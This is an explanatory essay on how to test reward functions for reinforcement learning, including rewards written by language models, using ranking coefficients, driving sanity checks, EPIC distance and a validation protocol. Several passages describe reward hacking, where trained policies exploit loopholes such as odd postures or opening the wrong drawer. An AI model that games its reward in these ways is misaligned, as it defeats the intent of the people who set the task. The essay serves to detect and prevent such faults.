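The totals should use the same discount factor as training, because it can change their order. Suppose a reward function gives 1 for every time step of waving. One Ant waves for ten steps and falls. Another spends ten steps finding its balance and then waves for 40. With a discount factor of 0.99, their totals are 9.6 and 29.9. With 0.85, which Text2Reward used for PPO on ManiSkill2, they are 5.4 and 1.3, so the Ant that falls has the higher total.

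### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

In their 2025 paper, Muslimani and colleagues developed this kind of test into the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It is a version of Kendall's tau that handles ties:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. A sparse reward for the Ant that gave 1 to rollouts A and B and 0 to the rest would never contradict the human ranking, but it would tie four of the ten pairs. Its coefficient would be 6 / √(10 × 6) = 0.77, slightly below that of the faulty code. The coefficient therefore depends on how finely a reward distinguishes between rollouts as well as on whether it orders them correctly.

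The coefficient can also compare rankings that include unreliable policies, so it can test how a reward treats risk. Muslimani and colleagues' driving reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, and its coefficient on those three outcomes is 1. They then add a car that crashes on one trip in ten. The reward ranks this car above the parked one, the human ranking puts it below, and the coefficient falls to (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

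Adding potential-based shaping to a reward can also leave the coefficient unchanged. This shaping is a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any score for how promising a state is. Over an endless run, the bonuses cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, so they can't change the order of rollouts that all start in the same way. In short clips, the last state's score also remains, and with γ = 0.99 it still has a weight of 0.37 after 100 steps.

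Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on the food-and-water grid. Values computed from 12 rollouts correlated highly with values from 1,200, which is encouraging, although a four-by-four grid has far less variety than a robotics task. Eleven practitioners then chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% when they also saw each function's coefficient. But the "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the same task metric that was used to judge which policies were better.

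Muslimani and colleagues used human preferences in their 2026 study of the lunar lander. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips and chose the better landing in each, giving priority to touching down on the landing pad. Practitioners who saw the coefficient produced better rewards and reported 30% less mental workload. The final test measured touching down on the pad too. So the evidence that ranking tests help also comes from tasks with a metric, though the method itself doesn't need one.

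### Sanity checks from driving

Some faults are obvious enough to find without recording a rollout. Knox and colleagues proposed eight sanity checks and applied them to published rewards for self-driving cars. One check compares the total reward of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with that of a car that stays parked. Of the nine rewards for which they could estimate totals, seven gave the crashing car the higher total.

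A stricter check asks how much risk a reward accepts. It looks for the probability p of a safe trip at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

reward for parking = p × (reward for a safe trip) + (1 − p) × (reward for a crash).

For the reward with values of 10, 0 and −50, p is 5/6, so the reward favours driving unless the car crashes on more than one trip in six. If each trip is 10 kilometres and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 kilometres. None of the nine published rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Even the strictest accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, which the researchers say nobody should judge by real-world standards.)

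People could likewise say whether they prefer an Ant that waves well in eight runs out of ten and falls in the other two, or one that waves weakly in all ten.

To look for loopholes, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a rollout with an unwanted behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the total rewards of the two versions. If the unwanted version gets a higher total, the reward probably has a loophole. Other checks look for outcomes that the reward leaves out or counts twice, and for shaping that could change which policy is best. GPT-4's cabinet reward is worth examining for this last problem because it rewards closeness to the handle at every step, which doesn't have the potential-based form, though this doesn't prove that the reward is faulty.

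Knox and colleagues also treat trial-and-error design as a warning sign. All eight research groups that described their design process to them had trained an agent, watched it and adjusted the reward until its behaviour was satisfactory. A reward designed this way may suit only one algorithm or one length of training. Eureka automates much the same loop, so the warning applies to its rewards too.

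*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people can't check by hand for every unintended incentive in a domain as complex as driving, and it calls for automatic validation. Until that exists, the checks are best at catching faults that someone has already thought of.

### Why a reward distance needs a reference

It would be convenient to measure a reward's quality without any people or rollouts of trained policies. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), the distance that Gleave and colleagues developed, may look like a way to do this because it involves no training. It has two steps. The first removes potential-based shaping by replacing each reward R with

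R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where a is the action and E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If shaping has lowered the reward for leaving state s, it has also lowered the average reward for leaving s, and the subtraction cancels the change. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two processed rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it into a distance:

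√((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they are perfectly correlated, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly opposed. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that two rewards with different numerical values can still be at distance 0 if they lead to the same best policies.

EPIC can find differences between rewards that rollouts miss. In one small grid, two rewards lead to the same route if the agent always moves as intended. If the agent sometimes slips, one of the rewards makes a detour worthwhile because it includes a large penalty next to the usual route. Rollouts without slipping could make the two rewards look equivalent, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

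But EPIC measures the distance between two rewards, so to check GPT-4's code for the waving Ant, somebody would have to supply a correct reward for comparison. A new task lacks this human reference. Gleave and colleagues suggest that, without one, researchers could compare rewards from different methods and put more trust in a large group of similar ones. Agreement is weaker evidence when the rewards all come from one language model with one prompt, because they may share a mistake. EPIC could still help researchers choose rollouts for a person to judge. If two candidate rewards are far apart, the rollouts that they rank most differently are good choices.

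### Behaviour that nobody sampled

Every test so far uses a limited set of rollouts or transitions, but training can lead a policy to high rewards outside that set. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show how misleading such tests can be. An agent has to move around a wall to a goal. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. On transitions from random movement, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017, smaller than the 0.069 for a reward learned from preferences. But policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.6 for the learned reward and −5.2 for the true one. Adding expert rollouts to the random ones exposed the fault by raising Mirage's distance to about 0.40.

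Gleave and colleagues also prove a guarantee. The loss from using the wrong reward is at most

16 × K × (size of the reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ),

where K is large if the sample contains too few of the transitions that the best policies use. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and have a typical size of 0.5, γ is 0.99 and the EPIC distance is 0.01. The loss is then at most 8K. Since no policy can collect more than 100 in total, the guarantee is empty once K exceeds 12.5.

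*CriticHack* cites *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025) for the general point that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret (the shortfall from the best possible result) after optimisation. For example, suppose the Ant's true reward is 1 per step for waving, and the code is right everywhere except in one odd posture, where it gives 10 instead of 0. If the sampled data contain that posture in one step out of 1,000, the average error is only 0.01. But a policy that learns to hold the posture gets 10 per step from the code and a true reward of 0.

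This argument applies whether the reward is a neural network or a Python function, and Mirage was designed by hand. Code that wasn't fitted to data has no training error, though. The nearest equivalent is its disagreement with people on the ranked rollouts, particularly if a search keeps revising the code until that disagreement disappears.

Written code has an advantage over a learned reward because people can read it. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that learned rewards give inaccurate values outside their training data. A formula stays the same everywhere, so a reader can see that a term like exp(20x) keeps growing and can try extreme values of x. The formula may still be wrong at those values, and readers sometimes miss errors. Results about learned rewards therefore show that code can fail in the same way, but not how often it does.

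### A protocol for one new task

The steps below combine these tests for a single task, again the waving Ant. None of the papers discussed above carried out all of these steps.

| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Write the criteria before anyone sees a rollout | Nobody fitted the definition of success to the results | Whether the criteria cover everything people care about |
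| Have people rank about 12 varied rollouts, and compare the reward's order | Wrong priorities in the code, before any training | What the code pays for other behaviour |
| Ask a person to write a baseline reward | Whether the model did better than that person | Whether a better designer would have won |
| Train several policies on each reward, with different random seeds | How much the result depends on luck | Whether other training settings would change it |
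| Have blinded raters apply the criteria | Whether outsiders see the task as done | Force, damage and anything else a video hides |
| Search for unwanted behaviour | That a particular fault occurs, and how often | That no other fault exists |

For the Ant, the criteria might require one foot to leave the ground at least three times in ten seconds while the other three feet stay down and the torso stays up. Someone who isn't running the search should write the criteria. That person could probably turn them into a short success metric, and this would be harmless as long as the search never used the metric.

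The rollouts for the ranking test can come from policies partly trained on different rewards, as in Muslimani and colleagues' work. A few can be chosen to show loopholes, such as flailing upside down. All the rollouts should start from the same position. Twelve rollouts give 66 pairs to compare. A reward that ranks a pair against a strongly held preference needs attention even if its overall coefficient is high.

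The person who writes the baseline should receive the same description as the model and the same number of training runs. Otherwise the comparison repeats an imbalance in Eureka's results, which compared 400 candidates with one expert reward. If five policies trained with different seeds all succeed, the success rate of future training runs could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. If ten out of ten succeed, it could be as low as 74%. Raters can follow the rules suggested earlier for the "lie down" task.

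To find unwanted behaviour, the researchers should list likely faults in advance and count them before and after training, including in rollouts that pass. In *CriticHack*, training on Robometer raised the share of all attempts that opened the wrong drawer by 15.7 percentage points, and nearly a third of that increase was in attempts that counted as successes. The researchers should also show people the rollouts with the highest reward, and train at least one policy for longer than the reward search did, since some loopholes take time to learn. If a fault never appears in 300 independent rollouts of one policy, its true rate in that policy could still be about 1%.

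Watching the results may convince people that their criteria were wrong. Knox and colleagues accept this as a good reason to change a reward, provided the change only makes it match the new understanding of the task. Researchers who revise their criteria should then publish both versions and repeat the test with new policies and new raters.

The protocol can measure people's disagreement about what success is, but can't remove it. Suppose two viewers differ on three of the Ant's ten pairs. A reward can agree with only one of them on each of those pairs, so its average tau across the two viewers can't exceed 0.7, however good the code is. Reporting each viewer's tau separately would show whose preferences the reward matches more closely.
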